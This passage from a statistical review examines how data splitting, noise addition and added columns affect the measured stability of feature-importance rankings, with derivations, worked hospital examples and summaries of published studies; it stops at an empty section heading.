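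Alelyani, Zhao and Liu (2011), in *A dilemma in assessing stability of feature selection algorithms*, had already pointed out problems with comparing features chosen from different training samples. Alelyani (2013), in *On Feature Selection Stability*, demonstrated the main problem, which is that measured stability depends on how similar the training samples are. Alelyani used five datasets, each with 85 to 180 data points and thousands of features, and ran five selection algorithms on ten random subsamples, each a quarter of the data, and then on ten identical copies of one subsample. Every algorithm had low stability on the random subsamples and perfect stability on the copies. When Alelyani replaced between 10% and 90% of a subsample's data points, stability tended to fall as the replaced share grew.

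Alelyani concludes that the usual scores can rank algorithms but cannot show whether any of them is stable, and proposes calling an algorithm stable if its average Jaccard similarity is at least as high as the average "similarity" of the training samples. This test works poorly because the formula for sample similarity computes an average distance between samples of the same class. More varied data would therefore raise the threshold instead of lowering it, and there is no reason to compare a distance with a Jaccard score. On one dataset, information gain (a score for how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class) passes with a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, which means two selections of equal size share only about 19% of their features.

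Even a comparison of how stable different methods are can depend on whether the subsamples overlap. In *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) selected 100 genes at a time to predict relapse in breast cancer. They measured how well the selections agreed in three settings: subsamples with a fixed overlap, halves with no patients in common, and four separate datasets. Results from the disjoint halves were much like those between datasets, but results from the overlapping subsamples were not. One method repeatedly discards the genes that contribute least to a linear classifier. Merging its selections from many bootstrap samples seemed to make it more stable on overlapping subsamples, but the gain seemed to vanish in the other two settings.

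They infer that instability comes mainly from small samples rather than from differences between groups of patients. This seems plausible, but the match between the settings supports it slightly less than it appears to. The lists from separate datasets came from full-sized samples, which raises agreement, while differences between the patient groups lower it. Some of the similarity to the disjoint halves could come from these two effects cancelling out.

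### The variance across splits

For a simple kind of importance score, we can calculate exactly how much splitting understates the variation. Suppose a feature's importance is the average of one number per patient, and these numbers have variance $s^2$ in the data. With all $n$ patients, the usual estimate of the variance of the average is $s^2/n$. This describes how much the importance would vary if the hospital repeatedly collected fresh samples of $n$ patients.

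If the analyst instead keeps drawing subsamples of size $fn$ from the same patients, the standard formula for sampling without replacement gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_f \mid \text{data}) = \frac{s^2}{fn}(1-f) = \frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

A smaller sample makes the average noisier, which divides the variance by $f$. But the subsample comes from a fixed set of patients and contains most of them if $f$ is large, which multiplies the variance by $1-f$. The result is 0.43 of the full-sample variance at $f = 0.7$ and exactly equals it at $f = 0.5$. Splits of 70% therefore understate the variation between fresh samples of full size, while half-sampling matches it, at least for an average.

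The same result follows from the overlap. When the analyst subtracts one replicate's importance from another's, the shared patients cancel, and only the unshared ones contribute to the difference. If two training parts each hold a share $f$ of the data and have a fraction $c$ of their members in common, the variance of the difference is $(1-c)/f$ times what it would be for two fresh samples of full size. Two random subsamples have $c = f$ on average, which gives the factor above. This version also covers schemes that fix the overlap:

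| Scheme, with 1,000 patients | Patients in each training part | Share in common | Variance relative to fresh full-size samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 999 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Random 90% | 900 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 900 | 89% | 0.12 |
| Random 70% | 700 | 70% | 0.43 |
| Random half | 500 | 50% | 1 |
| Bootstrap | 632 different | 63% | 1 |
| Two disjoint halves | 500 | 0% | 2 |

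The bootstrap's value comes from the variance of draws with replacement, because the overlap formula doesn't allow for repeated patients. The disjoint halves behave like two fresh samples of 500, so they overstate the variation between samples of 1,000. Consistent with this, Haury and colleagues found that some methods were more stable between datasets than between disjoint halves, which they attribute mainly to the larger training sets. Alelyani's quarter-size subsamples have a factor of 3, which makes them a much harsher test than collecting the whole dataset again.

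Leaving out one patient hardly changes the data, so a ranking will nearly always look stable. The jackknife corrects for this by multiplying the variance across subsamples by $f/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of the data in each subsample. For leave-one-out, this multiplier is $n-1$. *The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016) notes that deleting $d$ observations at a time requires a different constant, which here is $(n-d)/d$. The same correction applies to 70% splits. If a feature's importance has a standard deviation of 0.020 across the splits, its estimated standard error on the full data is $0.020 \times \sqrt{0.7/0.3}$, or about 0.031. This works only for the importance scores themselves, because there is no comparable multiplier for an average overlap or a Jaccard similarity.

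The factor $(1-f)/f$ can also hold for regression coefficients, even though they are not simple averages. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (2024) calculates the subsampling variance by dividing the variation across subsamples by $1-f$. When observations far outnumber features, the result approaches the variance of a fit to $fn$ fresh observations, which implies the same factor.

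In *Observations on Bagging*, Buja and Stuetzle (2006) showed a related equivalence between averaging models over subsamples and over bootstrap samples. Drawing a share $f$ of the $n$ observations without replacement has nearly the same effect as drawing $nf/(1-f)$ observations with replacement, so half-samples match the ordinary bootstrap and 70% subsamples match bootstrap samples 2.33 times the size of the data. Their proof covers a class of smooth statistics. The match also held "with surprising accuracy" in simulations with decision trees of up to 50 leaves, but these simulations tested averaged predictions, not how much importance scores vary.

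### How often a split reverses two features

A ranking changes when two features swap places. Suppose that age is ahead of blood pressure in the full data, and that the gap between their importance scores equals one standard error of the gap. Across subsamples, the gap varies around its full-data value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ standard errors. If it follows a normal distribution, a subsample puts blood pressure first with probability

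$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Two subsamples disagree with each other if exactly one of them reverses the order, which has probability $2P(1-P)$.

| Split fraction | Subsample reverses the full-data order | Two subsamples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 27% |

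The evidence about age and blood pressure is the same in all three rows, and only the analyst's choice of $f$ differs. A gap of one standard error is weak evidence by any usual standard, but an analyst who sees age ahead in 94 of 100 splits, as in the middle row, may feel about 94% sure of the order. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, which is just significant at the 5% level, would reverse in about 1 in 700 subsamples that each contain 70% of the data.

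The chance that a fresh sample of 1,000 patients would reverse the order depends on the true gap. If the true gap equals the estimate, the chance is 16%, the same as for half-sampling. But the estimate itself has error, and an analyst who allows for that and knows nothing else about the gap should expect a reversal 24% of the time.

The stability score also depends on which feature lists the analyst compares. *Identification of long non-coding transcripts with feature selection* (2017) describes a test that compares one reference list of features with the lists from 100 subsamples, using an 80% sample overlap. If the reference list comes from the full data, as in the middle column of the table, disagreements are only about half as common as between two subsamples. That kind of test will therefore give a better score than an average over pairs of subsamples, even with the same method and data.

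### Where the calculation fails

The variance formula assumes that the patients are independent, that importance is an average or nearly an average, and that training on 700 patients estimates the same quantity as training on 1,000. The reversal probabilities also assume a normal distribution. These assumptions fail in several common situations.

Decision trees make all-or-nothing choices. If age and blood pressure reduce the loss by almost the same amount at the first split, the tree picks the slightly better one, and that choice changes every split below it. Removing a few patients can then shift a large amount of importance from one feature to the other. A deep tree also has leaves with only a handful of patients, so its lower branches may change in every replicate, however large the dataset is. Randomness in the algorithm can add more variation.

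In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on one scale, the lasso keeps a feature only if its estimated coefficient before shrinkage is larger than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 2 and a feature's estimate is 2.3, both in standard errors from the full data. The lasso selects this feature on the full data, but with the same penalty it would drop the feature in 32% of subsamples that each contain 70% of the data. Estimates from smaller samples are noisier, and if the penalty were raised in proportion to the noise, to about 2.39, the lasso would drop the feature in 55% of the subsamples.

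This last effect can make a splitting test too pessimistic. The test examines models trained on 70% of the data, but the analyst will probably report the model trained on all of it. On the riboflavin data, each replicate selects from 4,088 genes using about 50 observations instead of 71. Haury and colleagues found that the number of samples had a very strong effect on the stability of gene lists, even for a plain $t$-test. Shared observations raise the score, while smaller training sets lower it. The formula gives the exact net effect for a simple average, but for most other methods $f$ alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

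Choosing $f = 0.5$ still leaves a problem with the shape of the distribution. When the subsample contains half the patients, its average and the average of the other half are equally far from the overall average, on opposite sides. The distribution across half-samples is therefore symmetric whatever the data look like. Babu makes a more general form of this criticism in *Subsample and Half-Sample Methods*. For a sample mean, the bootstrap corrects for skewness, but estimates from subsamples have no skewness, whatever the population. If a few extreme patients account for most of a feature's importance, half-sampling will give the right variance but the wrong distribution shape.

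Very small perturbations also cause a problem that scaling up the variance doesn't always fix. For quantiles such as the median, *The Jackknife Estimation Method* reports that the jackknife is consistent if it deletes more than $\sqrt{n}$ observations at a time, which means at least 32 with 1,000 patients. Rankings can change abruptly, much as medians do, and this is a reason to prefer splits that leave out a substantial part of the data.

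### What more repeats can and cannot do

With a limited number of replicates, the average score depends partly on which subsamples were drawn. Running more replicates reduces this simulation error without raising or lowering the score on average, so a test with ten replicates estimates the same value as a test with 1,000, but less precisely.

It is tempting to think that 4,950 pairs must make the error tiny, but the pairs are not independent. Each replicate takes part in 99 of them. If one unlucky subsample gives a strange ranking, all 99 of its scores fall together. Let $v$ be the variance of a single pair's score across random draws, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two pairs that have one replicate in common. For $R$ independent replicates from one dataset, the variance of the average is

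$$v\cdot\frac{4(R-2)\rho + 2}{R(R-1)}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ lies between 0 and 0.5. If it is 0.25, 100 replicates give as much information as about 99 independent pairs, and at the maximum of 0.5 they give only as much as 50. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, an analyst who treats all 4,950 pairs as independent would report a standard error of 0.002. With $\rho = 0.25$ the correct value is 0.015, seven times as large, and halving it would take 400 replicates. A practical way to estimate this error is the jackknife, which recomputes the average after leaving out each replicate in turn, along with all its pairs.

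Some uses of resampling need many more replicates than an average score does. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) estimates the variance of a forest's prediction from the bootstrap samples used to train its trees. With $B$ samples of $m$ draws each, the uncorrected estimate is too high by about $m\hat v/B$ on average, where $\hat v$ is the variance between single trees' predictions. For 1,000 patients and 100 trees, the excess is about ten times $\hat v$, which is large enough to obscure the variance being estimated.

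Repeating the split more times does not add new patients. As $R$ grows, the score approaches the average over all possible subsamples of these 1,000 people, and another 1,000 would have a different average. If the hospital's data include an unusual group of patients for whom weight matters a great deal, most subsamples will contain much of that group, and weight may rank high in nearly all of them. The standard error of 0.015 in the example does not account for this risk.

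### When the explained observations change too

Gan and colleagues' study sums local scores over the training set to produce a global ranking. With a ranking built this way, a new split changes both the model and the patients whose predictions the scores explain.

The second change can matter by itself. Suppose that kidney function only affects the predictions for the 50 dialysis patients among the 1,000, and that the model never changes. A 70% subsample contains 35 dialysis patients on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The summed importance of kidney function would then vary by about 9% from split to split, only because the number of dialysis patients varies. If the analyst computes importance on the 300 test patients instead, as people often do with permutation importance, each split has only about 15 dialysis patients and the variation rises to about 21%.

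The analyst can isolate the effect of retraining by setting aside a fixed group of patients before any splitting and explaining every replicate's model on that group. The resulting score will usually be higher, but it leaves out the variation that comes from explaining different patients. Someone who wants to know which features matter in the population should let both the training patients and the explained patients vary, since a new study would change both.

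Gan and colleagues had a similar problem measuring the stability of predictions. Two test parts that each contain 30% of the patients have only 9% of all patients in common, so comparing them directly would leave most of the predictions unused. Instead, they compare each patient's predictions across all the replicates in which that patient is in the test part, about 30 out of 100. For classification, they calculate the entropy of the predicted classes and convert it to a score with $e^{-\text{entropy}}$. If 27 of a patient's 30 predictions are "readmitted" and 3 are "not readmitted", the entropy is 0.33 and the score is 0.72. For regression, they use the standard deviation of the predictions in place of the entropy. The ranking score is instead an average over pairs of rankings, so a prediction score of 0.72 and a ranking score of 0.72 don't represent the same amount of stability.

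### Grouped and time-ordered data

Random splitting treats every row as an independent observation. If the hospital's file has one row per admission and each patient has five, a 70% split of the rows will include at least one row from 99.8% of the patients. Two subsamples would then contain nearly the same people. In the extreme case where a patient's five rows all carry the same information, the variance across splits is only 0.09 of the variance between fresh samples of patients, compared with 0.43 if the rows were independent. Splitting by patient avoids this problem by keeping all of a person's rows either in the training part or out of it.

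How much this matters depends on the data. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, compared 100 random 80/20 splits with a test that leaves out one whole group at a time. They measured predictive accuracy rather than interpretations, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the mean. On a dataset of 649 students from two schools, a linear model's $R^2$ fell from 0.242 under random splits to −0.097 on a school left out of training. On a much larger dataset with 22 groups, it fell only from 0.471 to 0.410. A feature ranking from the two-school data could easily look stable under random splits and still describe relationships that don't hold at a third school.

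Leaving out whole groups can also create artefacts. On another dataset, Ma and Zhang first got an $R^2$ of −2.03, caused by columns that recorded each student's topic. When a topic was left out of the training data, its column was constant there. After they removed these columns, the $R^2$ was 0.484. In a stability test, a column like that would get no meaningful importance in the replicates that leave out its group, and the ranking would seem to change only because of how the data were split.

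Data in time order need similar care, because neighbouring days are often alike. One of Gan and colleagues' regression datasets has 731 observations of bicycle rentals. If each row is one day, a typical day left out of a random 70% training split still has at least one of its two neighbours in the training part 91% of the time, so leaving it out removes little information. Drawing blocks of consecutive days or weeks is a more demanding test. If the first year is compared with the second, the rankings might disagree because people's habits changed, even if the method is perfectly stable within each year.

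## Noise addition as a test

Unlike splitting, noise addition keeps every observation but changes some of its values. In the hospital example, the analyst might add a random number with mean zero to each patient's age, blood pressure and weight, retrain the model, and repeat with new random numbers. Noise addition suits clusters and maps because the analyst can compare any two replicates on all 1,000 patients, while two 70% subsamples share only about half of them.

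The drawback of adding noise is that the analyst must also choose which values to perturb, how strongly, and with what kind of noise. A poor choice can move all the replicates in the same wrong direction, making a wrong ranking look stable.

### What to perturb

There are four main options:

- **Feature values.** The analyst adds noise to inputs such as blood pressure and leaves the outcomes alone. This imitates measurement error.
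- **A numerical outcome.** The analyst adds noise to, say, each patient's length of stay and leaves the features alone. This imitates the unexplained differences between patients with the same features.
- **Labels.** If the outcome is a category, such as "readmitted", the analyst changes some of the labels at random. This imitates recording errors.
- **The set of columns.** The analyst leaves the original values alone and adds columns of pure noise or noisy copies of existing features. This tests whether irrelevant or redundant features change the ranking of the others.

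Researchers who study circuits also add noise inside a neural network to find out what a component does. This intervenes on the model rather than perturbing the data.

Gan and colleagues added noise to feature values, but only for clustering and dimension reduction. They drew the noise from a normal or Laplace distribution with mean zero and a variance between 0 and 5, and ran each method 50 times, which gives 1,225 pairs of runs. In their appendix, they call feature importance reliable if it stays consistent under both random splits and noise, but they tested it only with splits.

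The noise level behind one of their main results is also ambiguous. For the stability of neighbours in maps, they report a standard deviation ("sigma") of 0.15, but they describe the sigma setting on their online dashboard as a variance. If 0.15 is actually the variance, it is nearly seven times the variance of 0.0225 that a standard deviation of 0.15 would give.

### Scale, shape and categories

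The effect of a given noise variance depends on the scale of the feature. Suppose the hospital measures kidney function by creatinine in the blood, which has a standard deviation of 0.4 mg/dL among its patients. Noise with a variance of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the noisy values have a correlation of only 0.49 with the originals. If the laboratory reports the same results in µmol/L, the standard deviation is about 35 and the same noise has almost no effect. The choice of unit could therefore determine whether kidney function keeps its place in the ranking.

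The usual solution is to standardise first, so that every feature has a variance of 1. Noise with a variance of $s$ then makes up a share $s/(1+s)$ of the noisy feature's variance. This is 2% for $s = 0.0225$, a third for $s = 0.5$ and 83% for $s = 5$, which is not a small perturbation. Gan and colleagues don't mention standardising when they describe the noise. If they left the features on their original scales, the same noise variance had little effect on some features and obscured others. In their Iris dataset, for example, sepal width has a standard deviation of about 0.44 cm, and noise with a variance of 5 has a standard deviation about five times as large.

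If the measurement error is known, it is a better basis for choosing $s$ than a round number. Suppose repeated blood pressure readings of one patient have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and readings across patients have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. A realistic value of $s$ for blood pressure is then $(8/20)^2 = 0.16$. Age needs hardly any noise because it comes from a birth certificate and is recorded almost without error.

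The shape of the noise matters less than its size, though it can matter for methods that are sensitive to outliers. At the same variance, a Laplace distribution produces more values very close to zero and more very far from it than a normal distribution. In a table with 1,000 patients and 20 standardised features, normal noise would move about 54 of the 20,000 values by more than three standard deviations of the noise, and Laplace noise about 287. Many random number generators take the Laplace distribution's scale parameter $b$ as input. The variance is $2b^2$, so an analyst who enters the intended standard deviation as $b$ gets twice the intended variance.

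Categorical features need a different scheme, because adding 0.4 to ward number 3 gives a ward that doesn't exist. Weak noise also has almost no effect on a column of zeros and ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, a decision tree that splits at 0.5 still recovers the original value for all but about 4 in 10,000 patients. The same noise does blur age and weight, so the test favours yes-or-no features.

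Data privacy researchers face the same problem when they disguise personal records. The course slides *MAT 4376 Data Privacy* (Kulik, 2025) list noise addition as a method for continuous data and PRAM, the post-randomisation method, as the alternative for categories. PRAM replaces each category at random according to fixed probabilities.

The simplest way to add noise to a yes-or-no feature is to flip each value with probability $p$. If the value is "yes" for a share $\theta$ of the patients, the expected share after flipping is $\theta + p - 2p\theta$. Suppose 5% of the patients are on dialysis and the analyst flips 10% of the values. The column then lists 14% of the patients as on dialysis, but only about a third of them are.

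A gentler scheme redraws each value with probability $q$ from the column's own distribution. This keeps the share at 5% on average, and the new column correlates with the old one at $1-q$. A standardised continuous feature with added noise of variance $s$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+s}$ with its original, so the analyst can match the noise levels of the two kinds of feature by setting these correlations equal. For $s = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.82, which corresponds to $q = 0.18$.

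### Feature noise changes the target

Splitting mainly makes estimates less precise. Feature noise does that too, but it also changes what the model estimates, even with unlimited data.

A linear model shows this exactly. Let the features be standardised with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and let the true coefficients be $\beta$. The analyst adds independent noise of variance $s$ to every feature. The noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the covariances between the features and the outcome remain $\Sigma\beta$. The variance of each feature rises by $s$, so the features' covariance matrix becomes $\Sigma + sI$. In a large sample, least squares on the noisy data therefore gives

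$$\beta_s = (\Sigma + sI)^{-1}\Sigma\beta.$$

This is the formula for ridge regression on the clean data with a penalty of $s$, so an analyst who adds feature noise to an ordinary linear model is in effect testing a ridge regression. The link between noise and penalties also holds beyond linear models. *Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge* (2022) credits Bishop (1995) with showing that noise in the training features has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss function.

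The penalty can change the order of the features. Take three features:

- $x_1$ has a coefficient of 1.
- $x_2$ has a coefficient of 0 but a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$.
- $x_3$ has a coefficient of 0.3 and no correlation with the other two.

The formula gives these coefficients:

| Noise variance $s$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
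| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The outcome doesn't depend on $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known, but $x_2$ ranks above $x_3$ when $s$ exceeds about 0.31. This happens because the noise obscures $x_1$, and $x_2$, which has its own separate noise, provides additional information about $x_1$'s value. As $s$ grows, the coefficients become proportional to $\Sigma\beta$, the covariances of each feature with the outcome, which here are 1, 0.8 and 0.3. Under strong noise, the ranking therefore reflects each feature's simple correlation with the outcome instead of what it adds to the other features.

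Comparing replicates with each other doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose $s = 0.5$, the dataset has 10,000 observations, and everything is normally distributed, with an error variance of 1 in the outcome. Then $x_2$ outranks $x_3$ in more than 99.9% of replicates. Nearly all replicates give the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, so their average overlap (AO) with each other is almost 1. The ranking from the clean data is $x_1, x_3, x_2$, and its AO with a typical noisy ranking is 0.83. The chance level of AO for three features is 0.67, so the rescaled agreement with the clean ranking is only 0.5.

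It therefore makes sense to report two scores: the average agreement between pairs of noisy replicates, and the average agreement between each noisy replicate and the clean result. If the first is high and the second is low, the noise has changed what the interpretation estimates. If both are low, the interpretation may be varying at random. Testing several noise levels also helps, because a shift caused by the noise should disappear as $s$ approaches zero. In the three-feature example, any level below 0.3 gives the right order in a large sample.

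For a linear model, the analyst can avoid the change of order altogether by drawing noise with the same correlations as the features. If the noise has covariance $s\Sigma$ instead of $sI$, the formula becomes

$$(\Sigma + s\Sigma)^{-1}\Sigma\beta = \frac{\beta}{1+s}.$$

Every coefficient then shrinks by the same factor, giving 0.67, 0 and 0.20 at $s = 0.5$. But this noise no longer imitates measurement error, since the errors of a blood pressure cuff and a weighing scale are usually unrelated. The formula also doesn't cover models with sharp thresholds. If the risk of readmission jumps at age 65 and the noise has a standard deviation of five years, a 67-year-old appears to be under 65 about a third of the time, so the jump becomes a gradual slope.

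### Outcome noise

Outcome noise avoids this shift in linear regression. If the analyst adds random numbers $W$ with mean zero to the outcomes $y$ and leaves the features alone, least squares gives the original coefficients plus $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top W$. This added term has mean zero, so the replicates scatter around the original coefficients.

Breiman used this kind of noise in 1996 to make procedures more stable. Ye (1998), in *On Measuring and Correcting the Effects of Data Mining and Model Selection*, used it to measure how strongly each observation's fitted value follows the noise in its own outcome, by adding small random numbers to the outcomes and refitting the model. The sum of these sensitivities over all observations is the "generalized degrees of freedom". It is ten for a linear regression with a fixed set of ten coefficients, and usually higher for a procedure that searches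 a long list for the best ten features, because the noise can also change which features it picks. Yuan and Yang (2005), in *Combining Linear Regression Models*, measured how much the fitted values move relative to the size of the noise, and used this to help decide whether to select one model or average several.

Both of these measure the stability of predictions. If two features are near-duplicates, however, noise can swap them in the ranking while barely changing the fitted values. *Measuring Stability of Feature Ranking Techniques* (Altidor, Khoshgoftaar and Napolitano, 2012) tests the rankings themselves by injecting noise into datasets to see how well different ranking methods hold up.

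### Matching outcome noise to a split

For a simple average, outcome noise and splitting are interchangeable. Let the outcomes have error variance $\sigma^2$, and let the added noise have variance $\gamma\sigma^2$. Across noisy copies of the same data, the average of $n$ outcomes varies with variance $\gamma\sigma^2/n$. Across random subsamples, its variance is $\frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$, where $f$ is the split fraction. These are equal when

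$$\gamma = \frac{1-f}{f}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

| Split fraction $f$ | Noise variance, relative to the error variance | Noise standard deviation, relative to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If a model of length of stay has errors with a standard deviation of 4 days, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 days matches a 70% split. Imitating the variation between fresh full-size samples requires noise with the same variance as the errors, or half-samples in a splitting test.

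Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, reach the same formula through Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. They show that noise of this size retains exactly the average information of all subsamples of size $fn$. In their theory, $\gamma$ is a variance ratio, but in their simulations they pair $f = 3/4$ with $\gamma = 3^{-1/2}$, or 0.58, which is the ratio of standard deviations. The variance ratio is 1/3, a difference that matters to anyone copying their settings.

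*Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) generalises the idea by splitting a single value $X$ into two pieces, $X + \tau Z$ and $X - Z/\tau$, where $Z$ is random noise with the same variance as $X$. If $X$ is normal and its variance is known, the pieces are independent, so an analyst can choose a model with the first and test it with the second. The first piece contains a share $1/(1+\tau^2)$ of the information, which is the formula above with $\gamma = \tau^2$. A stability test needs only the first piece, recomputed for many draws of $Z$.

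When the outcome is a count, such as a patient's number of admissions next year, Leiner and colleagues instead keep each admission with probability $p$ and drop it otherwise. For Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, the kept and dropped admissions are independent, and $p$ corresponds to the split fraction. Other statisticians developed this kind of division into independent parts, calling it data thinning. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) explains that the information in two independent parts adds up to the information in the whole.

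### Where the match fails

**The error variance is wrong.** The variance of the noise has to be proportional to the variance of the errors that remain after fitting, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Using the total variance of the outcome instead makes the noise too strong. If the features explain 60% of the variance, noise meant to match a 70% split matches a split of about 48%.

**The outcome has an unsuitable distribution.** Hospital admissions often vary more than Poisson counts do, because a few patients are admitted repeatedly. If the variance is three times the mean, thinning the counts with $p = 0.7$ produces only a third of the variance that 70% splits produce. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can flip labels, but this changes the target. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks every difference in readmission rates by a fifth. If only 10% of patients were readmitted, half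 of the resulting "readmitted" labels are false.

Some observations carry much more information than others. Suppose a regression line through the origin is fitted to 16 observations, with $x = 10$ for one of them and $x = 1$ for the rest. With an error variance of 1, the information about the slope is the sum of $x^2$, which is 115, and 100 of that comes from one observation. Noise with $\gamma = 1$ always leaves half of the information, 57.5. A half-sample has 107 if it includes the extreme observation and 8 if it doesn't, which also averages 57.5. But the variance of the estimated slope is the inverse of the information, and it averages 0.067 for half-samples and 0.017 for the noisy copies. Rasines and Young prove that, in general, splits that differ in information are on average less precise than noise with the same average information.

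Leiner and colleagues simulated 16 observations with 20 features, where one observation had extreme feature values. Over 500 trials, choosing features using outcomes with added noise found more true features and fewer false ones than choosing them using half of the observations. With larger samples and less skewed features, the two approaches performed about equally well.

Keeping part of every observation helps in choosing a good model, but it can hide a problem in a stability test. If weight ranks third because of one unusual patient, half-samples will leave that patient out half the time, and weight will then fall in the ranking. Outcome noise never removes the patient, so weight may stay third in almost every replicate.

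When there are many features relative to observations, splitting perturbs the estimates more than the formula implies, because a subsample changes the estimated correlations between the features and outcome noise does not. With 200 observations and 50 normally distributed features, the variance of a regression coefficient is proportional to $1/(100 - 51)$ in a half-sample and $2/(200 - 51)$ with matching noise. The half-sample variance is about 1.5 times as large.

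Rasines and Young compared data splitting with added noise on 100 simulated datasets, in which ten features had true coefficients from 1 down to 0.1 and the rest had coefficients of zero. For each dataset, they ran each selection method on 50 random subsamples and on 50 noisy copies containing the same amount of information as the subsamples. One method was the knockoff filter, which creates an artificial counterpart for each feature and selects the features whose measured importance clearly exceeds that of their counterparts. With $f = 1/2$ and 50 features, it selected the feature with a coefficient of 0.8 in about 77% of subsamples. With noise, the probability of selecting that feature was above 90% for most datasets. With the same data and selection method, a feature could therefore meet a 90% cut-off under noise but not under splitting.

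### Adding columns

Extra columns test something else. The original values stay exactly as they were, but each feature has more competitors.

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, added columns of pure noise to a dataset of 60 samples of human lung cells, some of them infected with influenza. The data covered 4,896 proteins and up to 138 metabolites (small molecules). A neural network processed the two types of measurement in separate branches, then combined them to predict infection. The researchers added 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 noise columns to the metabolites. Each column was normally distributed, with a mean and variance drawn from those of the real metabolites to match their scale. The researchers trained the network ten times at each noise level and ranked the features by SHAP, a widely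 used approximation of Shapley values. They then compared the rankings of the original features with those from the data without noise columns, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives the top places more weight.

Agreement with the clean ranking was generally high but fell steadily as the number of noise columns rose. When the researchers ranked metabolites and proteins together, even the most important metabolites gradually moved down the ranking. When they ranked only the metabolites, the noise didn't seem to change how much the ranks varied between training runs. The noise columns therefore seem to have lowered the metabolites' importance relative to the proteins more than they changed the order among the metabolites.

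Claborne and colleagues suspect that the network finds noise columns that happen to fit the training data. This is plausible because the sample is small. With 60 samples, the strongest correlation between the outcome and any of 100 pure-noise columns is typically about 0.34, and it rises to about 0.46 with 4,000 columns.

They also tried to keep the rankings stable by enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as they added noise columns. When the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, this made the rankings much more stable but worsened predictions on test data, while the predictions of the network with fixed layers stayed almost perfect. When it started with 512 units, the pattern reversed, and the fixed network had the more stable rankings. The effect of noise columns thus depends on the network as well as the data, so a result from one architecture may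 not hold for another.

Randomness in training also complicates the comparison. Across runs, some of the top-ranked molecules varied from the top 1% to the middle of the ranking, so part of the disagreement between a noisy and a clean ranking would occur even without the added columns. To isolate the effect of the columns, the analyst needs to measure, as a baseline, how closely the rankings from networks trained separately on the clean data agree.

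Pure-noise columns can also serve as a baseline for judging the original features. If the hospital's analyst adds 20 of them and weight ranks below several, the ranking gives no reason to think that weight matters. Ranking above all 20 is weaker evidence than it looks when there are many features. A useless feature that behaves just like the noise columns has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20, so among 100 such features about five would. The stability score should compare only the original features, because noise columns can take up places in the top ten and lengthen the ranked list, which changes the score expected by chance.

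Adding noisy copies of real features shows how a method divides credit between features that carry the same information. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 1 and an independent feature has 0.6. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the first, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gives the original and the copy 0.48 each and the independent feature 0.55. The most important feature falls to second place, although the copy adds no new information.

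Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, designed an importance score for closely related features. For each feature, the method finds a small group of closely related features and measures how much information the feature provides about the model's output beyond what the group provides. It then divides this amount by the information the feature and group provide together, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The score had its clearest advantage over SHAP and other methods in experiments that injected near-duplicate features. On real data, the comparisons were mixed and depended on the criterion.

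Counting only unique information can mislead when the copy is exact. Neither the original nor the copy adds anything beyond the other, so both score 0 and rank below the feature with a coefficient of 0.6. The top feature then looks irrelevant, whereas sharing the credit would only make it look weaker. A change in the ranking after adding copies may therefore reflect how the importance method handles redundant features rather than any uncertainty in the data.

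## How stable feature importance is under data splitting

The broadest evidence on feature importance under data splitting comes from the supervised half of the 2025 study by Gan and colleagues, which tested how stable rankings are within one method and between methods. They conclude that rankings are often unstable, that they are less stable than predictions, and that more accurate models do not tend to give more stable rankings. Their results support the first conclusion well, the second partly, and the third only weakly.

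### The datasets and methods

The study used 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. The number of features ranges from 7 in CPU, a dataset on computer processors, to 13,244 in the PANCAN tumour data. Five of the datasets have more features than observations.

Gan and colleagues computed importance in 20 ways, and their main figures show 13 of them:

- the coefficients of ridge regression (or its logistic version, for classification) and of a linear support vector machine (SVM), which in classification looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes
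- the built-in importance scores of a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones
- permutation importance and Shapley values, each applied to ridge, a forest and a neural network
- epsilon-LRP and guided backpropagation, which trace a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

The main figures show the average overlap (AO) of the top ten features across the 100 random splits. Cells are blank where a method exceeded the 12-hour limit.

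### Agreement within one method

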